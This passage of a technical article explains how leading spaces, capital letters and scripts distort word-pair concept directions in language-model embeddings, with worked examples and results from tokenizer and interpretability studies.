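The log-odds formula suggests why a model would have a direction for the leading space. Apply it to the two tokens for one word:

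log [P(" king" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(" king") − γ("king")).

After "Long live the", a space has to come next, so the model should make " king" far more likely than "king". After an opening bracket, the reverse is true. If the odds are 10,000 to 1 in each case, the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two unembeddings must change from about +9.2 to −9.2. The same applies to " queen" and "queen", or " table" and "table", since whether a space is due depends mostly on the text so far, not on which word comes next. The simplest solution is a single direction that separates spaced from unspaced unembeddings, with the sign of the context vector's component along it depending on whether a space is due.

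Most published evidence concerns the input embeddings. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an exercise by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, readers search for linear structure in the embeddings of a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Nanda lists "begins with a space" among the features that the embeddings represent strongly, but he gives no figure for it. He also found that a simple linear regression recovers the number of characters in a token very cleanly.

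For comparison, he averaged the differences between countries and their capitals. For countries left out of the average, the result explained 18.58% of the variance in the difference, against 0.25% for a random vector. This is clear evidence of a shared direction, but it leaves about four fifths of the variance unexplained. A property of form such as the leading space therefore doesn't need to be very large to have as much effect as the concept.

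Reading a feature from the embeddings does not show that the model uses it. One reader of the exercise removed the token-length direction from the embeddings of Pythia-70m, a very small model, and found almost no effect on its ability to break lines at a steady width. Another reader reported that the direction mattered a lot for line breaks in a different model. A concept direction computed by subtracting two token vectors includes any difference in leading spaces between the tokens, whether or not the model uses that difference.

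A more serious limitation is that a classifier can separate spaced from unspaced tokens even if the space doesn't have the same effect on every word. It works as long as the two groups lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Its success therefore doesn't show that the vector from "king" to " king" has the same length and direction as the vector from "table" to " table".

### How similar the two tokens are

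Hamilton and Mimno measured the cosine between the embeddings of tokens that differ only by a leading space in Llama 3.1. It averaged 0.369 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.386 in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.016 and 0.008 for random pairs of tokens. The two versions of a token are clearly related but not close. If all the vectors had the same length, a cosine of 0.369 would put the two versions about 80% as far apart as two random tokens.

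Schäfer and colleagues found a similar average, about 0.4, in a much smaller model that they trained on books with a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens. They also gave every token an exact copy and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred in the training text. Although the copies had the same meaning, their embeddings reached an average cosine of only about 0.8. The cosine was higher for frequent tokens than for rare ones, because the two vectors start from different random values and need many updates to converge. Some of the distance between a token with a leading space and the same token without one is therefore probably left over from the start of training, especially when one of them is rare. The rest should reflect differences in how the two are used.

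The researchers took 100 random pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space and compared the first occurrence of each token in the training text. In 53 pairs, the two tokens had very similar meanings. About half of the other pairs clearly differed in meaning, like "he" as a word and "he" in "breathe", and the rest were fragments too short to judge, such as "sche" in "schemed" and "Nietzsche". A list of counterfactual pairs contains whole words, most of them longer than "he", so the versions of each word with and without a space should have very similar meanings more than 53% of the time.

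Next, Schäfer and colleagues merged the twins, so that each pair shared one vector. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.80 to 22.14. They then added one extra vector, the same for all words, to the input wherever merging had removed the distinction, and perplexity fell to 21.92. The remaining difference from the original model was not statistically significant.

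The best evidence that the space has a largely uniform effect is that a single vector recovered about two thirds of the loss. The fraction is rough, because repeated runs varied by 0.11 to 0.17. The method worked less well when the researchers merged tokens that differed in spacing, capitals and plurals all at once. Even with one extra vector for each type of difference, the model remained significantly worse than the original. The researchers concluded that the differences between twins are too varied for one shared vector to capture.

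Land and Meister got a better result by merging only whole words. They put a marker on both sides of each word and write the space between two words as two markers. Using "|" for the marker, "the cat" becomes "|the||cat|", and "cat" has the same form after a bracket as after a space. Their models predicted English and Russian text significantly better than models with ordinary leading spaces, but showed no improvement on Korean. This is compatible with Schäfer and colleagues' result, because their merging gave the word "he" and the end of "breathe" the same vector, while the markers keep them apart. Land and Meister can't tell how much of their improvement comes from merging duplicates and how much from marking word boundaries, but it fits the view that the two forms of a whole word are nearly equivalent and that most of the harm from merging comes from treating word fragments as whole words.

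Less is known about unembeddings, which the standard method uses. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that clusters a model's unembeddings and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster, partly to merge tokens such as "What", "what" and " what". This merges twins only if they are close enough to fall into the same cluster. But they can't be very close along the space direction, because of the swing in log-odds between a bracket and "Long live the".

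### Matched and mixed pairs

Call the change from a word's unspaced token to its spaced one its space effect, s(w) = γ(" w") − γ("w"). For a counterfactual pair of words a and b, let d be the difference between the unspaced tokens, γ("b") − γ("a"). There are then four possible difference vectors:

| First word, a | Second word, b | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| unspaced | unspaced | d |
| spaced | spaced | d + s(b) − s(a) |
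| spaced | unspaced | d − s(a) |
| unspaced | spaced | d + s(b) |

The difference vector includes the full effect of a leading space if only one of the two words' tokens has one. If both or neither do, at most the difference between the space's effects on the two words remains.

Mixed pairs are easy to produce by accident. If a script splits each line of a file at the comma, "king, queen" becomes "king" and " queen", with a space before the second word. GPT-2's tokenizer will then return one unspaced and one spaced token for every line. A script can also create mixed pairs if, to avoid discarding pairs, it tries both forms of each word and keeps whichever is a single token. Any of the 5,178 words that Land and Meister counted can then end up in a mixed pair.

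A small example shows how much damage a few mixed pairs can do. Describe each difference vector by two coordinates, its length along the concept axis and its length along the space axis, with the two axes at right angles. Suppose that a space adds 4 units along the space axis, and that a list has ten pairs. Eight are matched and give (1, 0). In the other two, the first word is spaced and the second isn't, which gives (1, −4). The mean is

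(8·(1, 0) + 2·(1, −4)) / 10 = (1, −0.8).

The average difference, (1, 0.8), has length √(1 + 0.64) ≈ 1.28, so its cosine with the concept axis is 1/1.28 ≈ 0.78. The estimate is about 39 degrees off, even though all ten differences contain the full concept and eight contain nothing else. With one mixed pair (where only one word has a leading space) instead of two, the cosine would be 0.93, and with five it would be 0.45. If the file were split at commas, all ten differences would be (1, 4) and the cosine would be 0.24. The space effect's length of 4 is only illustrative, and a shorter one would cause less error.

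The leave-one-out test would not expose the two mixed pairs as bad. Removing one of them leaves a mean of (1, −0.44), and the removed pair's projection onto that direction is about 2.5, compared with 0.75 when a matched pair is removed instead. The mixed pairs look like the best examples of the concept because they are longer and each is tested against a direction that the other has tilted towards it. Cosines, which ignore length, are 0.62 for a mixed pair and 0.75 for a matched one, so both projections and cosines are worth checking.

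The error also affects steering. Suppose we add t times the vector (1, −0.8) to a context vector, and ordinary dot products apply in these coordinates. The log-odds of " queen" over " king" rise by t, as intended, but the log-odds of the unspaced "queen" over " queen" rise by (−0.8)·(−4)·t = 3.2t. After "Long live the", the unspaced token starts out so much less likely than " queen" that a small t won't matter, but a larger t could make the model write "thequeen".

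### When matching is not enough

Matching the two forms removes the space completely only if s(a) = s(b), that is, if the space has the same effect on both words. The log-odds formula shows what this would require. For every text x, we would need

λ(x)·(γ(" b") − γ(" a")) = λ(x)·(γ("b") − γ("a")).

For a concept direction to be the same with and without the leading space, the gap between the two words' scores would have to be the same in both cases. This isn't true for "he" and "she". After "breat", the unspaced "he" is much more likely than "she" because it completes "breathe", but " he" has no such advantage over " she". The two gaps could be much closer for "actor" and "actress", which seldom continue other words.

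Over a long list, random differences between space effects tend to cancel, but a consistent difference between the first and second words does not. This could happen if the second words are rarer, as feminine and derived words often are. The unspaced token of a rare word gets few updates, so training may not have moved it the full distance from the spaced one. Suppose the unspaced token lies 4 units below the spaced one for every first word but only 3 units below for every second word. Ten spaced pairs would still give (1, 0), but ten unspaced pairs would give (1, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.71, which is lower than for the list with two mixed pairs, even though every pair here is matched.

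For English words in running text, two spaced tokens are usually the better choice. They are more frequent, so their vectors are better trained, and they cannot come from the middle of another word. Unspaced pairs make more sense for studying code or the beginnings of lines, and writing systems without spaces need a different rule. The researcher's script should request the chosen form explicitly and drop any pair in which only one word has a single token in that form. If this leaves too few pairs, a regression can estimate the average effect of the space and subtract it from pairs that mix the two forms, but the part of the effect specific to each word will remain.

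## Capital letters

Capital letters, like leading spaces, add vocabulary entries for the same word. English text contains "king", "King" and "KING", each with or without a space in front, so one word can have six entries. Land and Meister counted these entries for 3,784 common English words that GPT-4's tokenizer stores whole. The words have 4.2 entries on average, and 771 of them have all six.

### Which forms the tokenizer splits

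A word's all-capitals form is usually its rarest, so byte-pair encoding is most likely to split that form into several tokens. Even among the 3,784 common words, about four fifths lack a token for at least one of the six forms.

Words with only the first letter capitalized more often have their own token, but most still lack one. Among words whose lowercase form is a token in Llama 3's vocabulary, Reif and colleagues found about 6,000 whose capitalized form is also a token and 8,400 whose capitalized form is not. The single-token filter therefore removes more than half of the possible lower⇒upper pairs. The remaining pairs over-represent words that often start a sentence or are also names, because their capitalized forms are frequent.

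### What a capital stands for

"King" can start a sentence, precede a monarch's name, be a surname or appear in a film title. The token has a single unembedding for all these uses, so it should resemble a blend of the vectors that each use would have on its own, much as the vector for "bas" blends several words. The difference γ("King") − γ("king") then includes whatever distinguishes people called King from monarchs, as well as the effect of starting a sentence. "Always" is rarely a name, so its difference from "always" should mostly reflect sentence starts and headings.

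Capitalizing both words of a pair removes the effect that a capital has on every word, but not the meanings particular to each capitalized word, such as "King" as a common surname and "Queen" as a rock band. This problem is probably modest for most words. Schäfer and colleagues judged tokens that differ only in a capital to be generally very close in meaning, but many of their pairs that differ only in a space were not.

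Full capitals have other uses, such as acronyms, headings and emphasis. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the case of their prompts and measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Fully capitalizing a phrase within lowercase text raised attention to it in every text model they tested except those that reason at length before answering. The extra attention did not reliably improve the answers. These results concern how models process a prompt, not their unembeddings, but they suggest that "KING" differs from "king" by more than "King" does. Computing a direction from a list that mixes the two kinds of capitals would then average two different changes.

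### Adding a capital to a new word

If capitalization has a consistent direction, it should be possible to compute it from some words and apply it to others. Reif and colleagues tested this in a paper that appeared at the ACL conference in 2026. They started with pairs of single tokens that differ in one change only, so "walk" and "Walk" qualify but "walk" and "Walked" do not. They then averaged the differences between the input embeddings, e:

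o = (1/n) Σᵢ [e(capitalized wordᵢ) − e(base wordᵢ)].

The vector o is the same mean difference that Park and colleagues use, but computed from embeddings instead of unembeddings. Adding o to the embedding of any lowercase word gives a candidate vector for its capitalized form, whether or not that form has its own token.

A word without its own token has no vector to compare the candidate with. The researchers therefore used Patchscopes, a technique that gets the model to express a vector as text. The prompt is a placeholder repeated four times, with a comma after each. The researchers replace the placeholder with the candidate vector and let the model continue. After four repetitions, a model tends to write the item again, and the trial succeeds if it writes the intended word in the intended form. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) had applied Patchscopes to the internal vectors of words that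 the tokenizer splits.

Models also process a word further after looking up its embedding, so the researchers added a second test. They fed the candidate vector to the model without any context, took the resulting vector from each of the first ten layers, and inserted each one into the prompt. They counted a success if at least one of these vectors gave the right word, which is a generous measure because every word gets ten attempts.

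The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B from the 2025 version of the paper. The first percentage in each cell is for the candidate vector, and the second is for the early layers.

| Change | Words with their own token | Words without one |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 80%, 89% | 72%, 85% |
| Plural noun | 92%, 96% | 30%, 56% |
| Past tense | 71%, 81% | 9%, 29% |
| -ing form | 83%, 93% | 17%, 34% |
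| All derived words | 31%, 45% | 0%, 3% |

The right-hand column is the more reliable test, because most words in the left-hand column also helped determine the average. This overlap hardly matters for capitalization, where each word contributes about one part in 6,000, but it matters a lot for derived words. For example, the offset for "-ic" came from two words and worked on both of them, but on only 4% of about 400 new words.

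Capitalization loses eight points on words without a token, whereas plurals and past tenses each lose 62. One likely reason is that any word can start a sentence, so nearly every capitalized form probably appears many times in the training data, even if the tokenizer splits it. Many of the other forms on the list are rare. For example, the database includes past tenses of nouns that are only occasionally used as verbs, and these may hardly ever appear in the training data. For derived words, the model often output the base word, as if the offset had not been added.

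Two other models gave similar results for capitalization. Qwen2.5-7B named 72% of the words with a token and 74% of those without. OLMo-2-7B named 80% of the words with a token and 50% of those without, but the second figure rose to 85% after the early layers. This model seems to need more processing to recognize a new capitalized word.

The researchers also tested German, Russian and Spanish, using EuroLLM-9B. Success rates for the candidate vector itself were:

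| Language | Change | With a token | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Capitalization | 95% | 74% |
| German | Verb forms | 82% | 36% |
| Russian | Capitalization | 97% | 88% |
| Russian | Noun forms | 63% | 21% |
| Spanish | Capitalization | 97% | 90% |
| Spanish | Noun forms | 76% | 46% |

In all three languages, capitalization carries over to new words much better than the verb and noun forms in the table do. After the early layers, capitalizing new words succeeded 89% of the time in German, 96% in Russian and 97% in Spanish. Russian adjective endings do just as well as capitals, at 89%, though on only 94 new words. The capitalization rates are higher than in English, but that may be due to the model, and some samples are small. The Russian rate comes from 66 words, and the German offset from only about 200 pairs. Most of those pairs are probably verbs, adjectives and other words,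 because German nouns always have a capital and so lack an ordinary lowercase partner.

### Whether one vector is enough

Patchscopes shows that the model recognizes the sum of a word and an offset, but not that this sum is close to the learned vector. A model that can recognize misspelled words may also recognize a rather inaccurate vector. Also, the results above are for input embeddings, while the standard concept direction is computed from unembeddings.

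Reif and colleagues also computed a second set of offsets from the unembeddings, trained the offsets briefly, and used sums in place of about 10,000 tokens in Llama 3. The average score on nine benchmarks fell only from 62.9 to 62.1, but the score on a trivia test that requires exact answers fell by 8.3 points. The researchers suspect that the model's last layers separate a word from its other forms, and that this no longer fits the simplified output vocabulary. The replaced tokens included plurals and verb forms as well as capitals, so capitals may not have caused the loss. In the ACL version of the paper, they also apply the idea to models trained from scratch and estimate that it could free 10% to 40% of the vocabulary.

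Land and Meister tried a more drastic change by taking case out of the word tokens. Their tokenizer writes "Ash" as a title-case code followed by "ash", and "ASH" as an upper-case code followed by "ash". Reverse-engineering of the tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude inspired the scheme. In all four comparisons with otherwise identical tokenizers, the codes improved predictions of English and Russian text, though by half a percent at most. Models therefore seem to lose little when "King" and "king" share a vector and a separate code marks the capital. If a tokenizer always kept the code and the word apart, a difference in case could not affect the difference vector for two words. However, the tokenizer can still merge a frequent code and word into one token, which gives the capitalized word its own vector again.

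Some models also seem to capitalize words by adding a vector. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium, an early model, on questions whose answer was a capitalized colour name. When the answer was "Brown", for example, the model's running state first pointed to "brown", then to "Brown" in the later layers. A feed-forward layer made this change by adding a vector to the running state.

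The researchers copied this vector from a single prompt. They gave the model a meaningless repeated sequence of words and, as it was about to repeat a word, replaced the output of the last six feed-forward layers with the copied vector. The capitalized form of the word became the top prediction 53.5% of the time. The same procedure worked 21.3% of the time for turning a country into its capital city and 7.8% of the time for forming the past tense. The capitalization vector had no real effect on only about 4% of the words. A single vector therefore raises the score of the capitalized token for most words, which fits the idea that the unembeddings share a capitalization direction.

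A shared direction still doesn't mean that a capital has the same effect on every word. Suppose it did, so that γ("King") = γ("king") + u and γ("Queen") = γ("queen") + u. For any text x, the log-odds formula would then give

log [P("King" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·u = log [P("Queen" | x) / P("queen" | x)].

If capitalizing a word always added the same vector u, the model would prefer the capitalized form of both words or of neither in any given context. Park and colleagues list LLaMA-2's most likely words after "Long live the", before any steering, as "king", "King", "Queen" and "queen", in that order. The model prefers "king" to "King" but "Queen" to "queen", so even this one context rules out a perfectly uniform capital effect in LLaMA-2. The difference may arise because "Long live the Queen" referred to a particular person for the seventy years of Elizabeth II's reign, and writers tend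 to capitalize the title of a particular monarch.

### Capitals in translation pairs

A capital direction is useful when capitalization is the concept of interest. It causes trouble when the concept is something else and the two words in a pair follow different spelling rules. Park and colleagues give one example from each of their four lists of translations:

| Concept | Example pair | Change of case |
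|---|---|---|
| English⇒French | April, avril | capital lost |
| French⇒German | ami, Freund | capital gained |
| German⇒Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | capital lost |
| French⇒Spanish | année, año | none |

English, unlike French and Spanish, capitalizes the names of months, weekdays and languages.

The researchers also computed a lower⇒upper direction from 34 pairs such as "always" and "Always", and compared it with the other concept directions under the causal inner product. It overlapped with every language direction except French⇒Spanish. They suggest that French⇒Spanish is the exception because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while English and German each have their own.

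The mismatch δ, the share of pairs that gain a capital minus the share that lose one, makes this explanation more precise. If the capital direction is as long as the concept part and at right angles to it, the cosine between the estimated language direction and the capital direction is

δ / √(1 + δ²).

A mismatch of 0.5, for example, gives a cosine of 0.45. The French⇒German list should have a positive mismatch and the German⇒Spanish list a negative one. If both lists contained the same words, the mismatch for French⇒Spanish would be the sum of these two, which would cancel. This matches the one exception Park and colleagues found.

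The explanation is less certain for English⇒French, because most English nouns have no capital. If "April" and "avril" were the only mismatch among the 46 pairs, the cosine would be about −0.02, hardly larger in magnitude than for two random vectors. It would take about five such pairs to reach −0.1, and they can be counted from the word list. The signs of the cosines would also help test the explanation, since they should be positive for French⇒German and negative for the other two, but the published comparison shows only absolute values.

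### Contamination or a real connection

The overlap could be an error in the estimate. The model may represent language and capitalization independently, and the language direction may pick up capitalization only because the word lists contain mismatched pairs. If so, removing those pairs would make the overlap disappear.

Alternatively, language and capitalization may really depend on each other. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable only if all four combinations of their values exist. Verbs meet this condition, since "venir", "Venir", "kommen" and "Kommen" are all correct in French or German. Nouns don't, because of "ami", "Ami", "freund" and "Freund", "freund" is a spelling mistake in standard German. The theory requires orthogonal directions only for separable concepts, so an overlap among nouns would not contradict it. Connecting language with capitalization would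 also help a model predict text, since a capital in the middle of a sentence is much more likely in German than in French.

Both possibilities could be true, and the spelling rules that Park and colleagues mention could produce either. At least some contamination seems hard to avoid, because the difference between "ami" and "Freund" includes a capital whatever else the model has learned, and averaging removes it only if other pairs have the opposite mismatch. Pairs with matching case, such as "venir" and "kommen", could settle whether there is a connection beyond this contamination. If a direction computed from them still overlapped with lower⇒upper, the word list's capitals could not be the cause.

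The capital component is a problem either way for anyone using the direction to detect German. Suppose the direction has a mismatch of 0.2, and the odds of a capital go from 1,000 to 1 against in the middle of a French sentence to 1,000 to 1 in favour at the start of the next. The dot product λ(x)·u then rises from about −6.9 to 6.9. This raises the French⇒German score by 0.2 × 13.8, or about 2.8, so the text would look more German only because a new sentence is about to start.

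### Steering with a list that keeps its case

The words in pairs such as "actor" and "actress" have the same case, so the male⇒female direction should contain little or no capitalization. The steering experiment on LLaMA-2 supports this, since adding the direction left the probability of "King" relative to "king" about the same.

This is weaker evidence than the number of test contexts suggests. Park and colleagues used 15 texts, and in each they added the same vector, v = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, multiplied by a strength α. The log-odds of "King" over "king" change by

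(λ(x) + αv)·(γ("King") − γ("king")) − λ(x)·(γ("King") − γ("king")) = αv·(γ("King") − γ("king")).

The context vector cancels, so the change must be the same for all 15 texts. The experiment therefore amounts to one measurement on one word, which shows that the male⇒female direction is nearly orthogonal to the difference between "King" and "king".

The same experiment gives a different result for "queen". After "Long live the", "Queen" ranked above "queen" at a steering strength of 0.1, but below it at 0.2 and above. The steering must have lowered the odds of "Queen" relative to "queen", so the male⇒female direction is not orthogonal to the difference between them. We can't tell from the rankings how large the effect is, and it may be small. Still, a test of whether a direction is independent of case should include both words of a pair, and preferably several pairs.

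## Writing systems

The pairs so far have all used the Latin alphabet, so a researcher could match the two words in spacing and capitals. This stops working when one of the words is in another script. Chinese, Japanese and Thai normally have no spaces between words, and Chinese, Arabic and Hindi have no capital letters. The English word for a cat can be any of four tokens, " cat", "cat", " Cat" or "Cat", depending on where it appears in the text, while the Chinese word is written "猫" in all of these places.

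Subtracting γ(" cat") from γ("猫") therefore compares a token for one position with a token for every position. At the start of a line, " cat" is very unlikely because English would have "Cat" there, while "猫" is as good as anywhere else. The log-odds of "猫" over " cat" rise at that point even if the next word is no more likely to be Chinese. A fairer comparison sets "猫" against all the English forms f together:

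log [P(猫 | x) / Σ P(f | x)] = λ(x)·γ(猫) − log Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(f)).

The right side is not linear in λ(x), so no single difference vector can replace it.

Averaging over a list doesn't help either. If every English word on the list has a leading space and no Chinese word does, the mean difference is

γ̃ = c + u(script) − u(space) + noise,

where c is the change of language. Every pair contains all three changes, so a regression has no way to tell them apart. Using "cat" instead of " cat" removes the space but brings in the other uses of unspaced tokens, and the script still changes in every pair.

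### Characters that take several tokens

Computers store most text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for a Hindi letter or a common Chinese character. The Hindi letter "न", for example, is the byte sequence E0 A4 A8. In *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, a report on a tokenizer for Indian languages, Shravan (2026) explains that a byte-level tokenizer starts with these bytes as three separate symbols and merges them only if its training text contains enough Hindi. Without those merges, the letter always takes three tokens.

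The same vocabulary can cover one script well and another badly. Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral with about 131,000 tokens, has no tokens for the script of Odia, a language of eastern India. It splits an Odia sentence of 37 characters into 99 tokens. Exactly that number would result if each of the 31 Odia letters and signs took three tokens, and the five spaces and the final punctuation mark took one each. Shravan's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of the same size, uses 21 tokens for the sentence.

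Newer vocabularies can be worse at representing characters as single tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer has single tokens for characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, while Llama 3's splits them into pieces, according to *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose a script.

A single byte carries very little meaning. The byte E0 begins every letter of the main Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Odia and Thai alphabets, so its unembedding should blend words from all these languages. E0 has the same problem as "bas", but on a much larger scale.

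When a character is split into several tokens, how much those tokens reveal about it also depends on the script. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested ways to replace the tokens with a single new vector built from existing ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the final hidden states stayed very close to the originals for traditional Chinese. For Amharic, the similarity was extremely low when the new input embedding came from a local method, which relies on the nearest known examples. The paper suggests that the tokens of a Chinese character may be more distinctive than those of an Amharic letter. This seems plausible, because the letters in the main Amharic block all start with the same byte, while common Chinese characters start with one of six.

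### Three pairs taken apart

The table shows one pair for each of three scripts. The English words are common enough to be single tokens.

| Pair | Tokenizer | Change of script | Leading space | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " flower", "花" | Llama 2 | Latin to Chinese | lost | 1 and 1 |
| " school", "विद्यालय" | Tekken | Latin to Devanagari | missing here, but Hindi has spaces | 1 and 2 |
| " language", " ଭାଷା" | Tekken | Latin to Odia | becomes a separate token | 1 and 13 |

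The Chinese example comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), and the Hindi count comes from Shravan. The Odia count follows from the sentence above, because the word has four characters at three tokens each, plus one token for the space. All three pairs also change the language and lose the distinction between capital and small letters.

Only the Chinese pair passes the single-token filter, and a carelessly written script could drop it too. Llama 2's tokenizer normally adds a space before the text. Chinese text rarely has a space before a character, so the vocabulary probably has no token for "花" with a space in front, and the tokenizer will return two tokens, a space and "花". Wendler and colleagues avoided this by searching the vocabulary directly for Chinese words whose English translation is also one token, which gave them 139 words.

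### Do token vectors separate by script?

The main evidence comes from *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, in which Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) studied the input embeddings of two multilingual models, XLM-RoBERTa-XL and mT5-XL. They sorted tokens by script instead of language because many strings belong to several languages, such as "war", which is an English noun and a German verb. For each script, and for categories such as numbers and punctuation, they trained a linear classifier on a balanced set of tokens and tested it on tokens left out of training, where guessing would be right half the time.

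| Model | Average accuracy | Scripts and other categories among a token's 50 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-XL | 99.24% | 1.64 |
| mT5-XL | 93.32% | 7.61 |

The two models have similar classifier accuracies but quite different nearest neighbours. In XLM-RoBERTa, the tokens closest to "Nike" are mostly other brands in Latin letters, such as Adidas and Sony. In mT5, they include the Japanese, Arabic and Korean spellings of Nike. Both models encode the script, but mT5 places words with the same meaning close together even when their scripts differ. Script should therefore make up a much smaller part of a translation pair's difference vector in mT5 than in XLM-RoBERTa, and a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how large that part is.

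The test also can't fully separate script from language. Thai script and the Korean alphabet are each almost always used for a single language, so a classifier could succeed by detecting either the script or the language. Only widely shared scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, require it to group several languages.

The evidence for unembeddings is less direct. Wendler and colleagues mapped Llama-2-70B's intermediate states together with the output tokens for a set of English words and their Chinese translations. A state lies close to a token on the map if the state gives that token a high probability. The English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters. The method set all distances between tokens to the same value, so the clusters must come from states that give high probability to many tokens of one language at once. One would expect this if the unembeddings in each group share a component,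 but the map doesn't provide a classification accuracy and again mixes language with script. Training Wen-Yi and Mimno's classifier on a current model's unembeddings would be a more direct test and would take little compute.

### How many words each language keeps

The scarcity of single-token words is often a bigger obstacle than the geometry. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) measured the share of words that 24 tokenizers keep whole, using 100 Wikipedia articles in each of 15 languages. The table gives percentages for six of the tokenizers.

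| Tokenizer | English | French | German | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70 | 55 | 50 | 29 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 64 | 43 | 34 | 21 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 64 | 43 | 35 | 20 | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 | 73 | 55 | 52 | 24 | 20 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (Tekken) | 59 | 44 | 39 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 10 |
| BLOOM | 59 | 51 | 34 | 21 | 30 | 50 | 4 |

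Llama 2 keeps more English and German words whole than Llama 3.1, which is surprising because Llama 3.1's vocabulary is four times as large. The difference is probably due to leading spaces. Chiu reports 1.55 tokens per English word and 5.14 characters per token for Llama 3.1, which implies about eight characters per word, too many for English even with the space included. The per-word figures therefore probably come from words tokenized one at a time, with a space added for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1. A researcher who looks up words with a leading space should find more whole words in Llama 3.1 than the table shows. Because of this inconsistency, comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

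These figures count common words each time they occur, so they overstate the coverage of a word list. Wendler and colleagues counted distinct words, mostly simple nouns, and found that Llama 2 had single tokens for 31 of 56 French words, 45 of 104 German words, 15 of 115 Russian words and only one of 99 Estonian words. Estonian uses the Latin alphabet, so a familiar script does not guarantee good coverage. Vietnamese also uses Latin letters, but with many accents, and Llama 3.1 keeps only 12% of its words whole.

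Splitting Chinese, Japanese or Thai text at spaces often produces whole phrases instead of words. A fixed word list avoids this problem. In *Beyond Fertility*, Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) ran translations of 1,000 common words through six tokenizers. English had the most words encoded as single tokens, and Hindi had the fewest. Chinese also had many, especially with Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

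Even so, some vocabularies keep many Hindi words whole. Shravan found an average of 1.39 tokens per Hindi word with Gemma 3's tokenizer. Since a split word has at least two tokens, at least 61% of the words in the measured text must be whole. With OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average is 1.64, so at least 36% must be whole. Odia words average 4.8 tokens with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 6.8 with gpt-oss's. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that 22 of 25 Indian languages need 1.6 to 2.6 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, while Odia and Santali need 5 to 14 times as many. A list of word pairs is therefore realistic in Hindi for some models, but not in Odia.

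Reif and colleagues switched to models with better vocabularies for Arabic, German, Russian and Spanish, which provides more pairs but makes comparison harder. Their Arabic vectors come from ALLaM, in which about half of the 64,000 tokens are for Arabic, and their English vectors come from other models. The angle between directions from two different models is not meaningful, because each model has its own vector space. EuroLLM is more useful for comparison because it covers two languages in Latin script and one in Cyrillic within a single model.

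### The bilingual contrasts of 2026

Marinov and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing eight languages that use the Latin alphabet. Four are Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four are Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). Pairing each language with every other gives 28 contrasts. The word pairs for English, German, French and Spanish come from word2word, a collection of bilingual dictionaries, and the words for the other four languages come from Google Translate.

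One study found that directions between pairs of languages were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product when the pairs had no language in common. Related languages were closer together, and the four languages in each family roughly formed a tetrahedron.

None of this can reflect a change of script, because there isn't one. Some of it would also appear without any linguistic structure. Four points always form a tetrahedron of some shape unless they happen to lie in one plane. Contrasts with a language in common should overlap too. Suppose each language adds its own vector to its words, and these vectors have length one and are mutually orthogonal. Writing e, f and g for English, French and German, the cosine between English⇒French and English⇒German is

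(f − e)·(g − e) / (√2·√2) = 1/2.

The more informative results are that some languages are closer together than others, and that each tetrahedron is roughly orthogonal to the direction for its whole family.

Spelling could still explain part of the closeness. The word "hand" is the same string in English, Dutch and Swedish, so it has one token and one vector, and for this word the difference between any two of these languages is zero. The single-token filter probably favours such words, because these models' vocabularies contain few Dutch or Swedish words and a string is more likely to have a token if it is also common in English. Wendler and colleagues removed translations that shared a first token with the English word, but Marinov and colleagues describe only the single-token filter. Repeating the analysis without words spelled the same in both languages would show how much of the similarity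 depends on shared strings.

The researchers suggest that shared spelling contributes to the geometry, and they link the overlap between German and capitalization to German spelling rules. They also list using only one alphabet as a limitation. Adding Russian and Polish would be a good test, because Polish is related to Russian but uses Latin letters, as German does. Polish should be closer to Russian if language family matters most, and closer to German if script matters most.

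Adding the language directions to context vectors shifted the log-odds of the chosen tokens in the expected direction, but gave only limited control over the models' output. The researchers expect reliable control to require dealing with tokenization and with how models generate text one token at a time.

### Separating script from language

The opposite design keeps the language constant and changes the script. Serbian suits this design because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and the two scripts convert almost letter by letter. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) tested Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters on 30 sets of Serbian sentences. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence share no word tokens. Karne used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many mostly inactive features, and compared the features active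 at the last token.

The same sentence in the two scripts had an average feature overlap of 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. Paraphrases within one script had an overlap of about 0.54, so rewording a sentence changed the features slightly more than changing its script. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Much of the meaning within the model therefore doesn't depend on the script. These results don't show whether the same is true of the vocabulary vectors, which the model can't adjust to the sentence.

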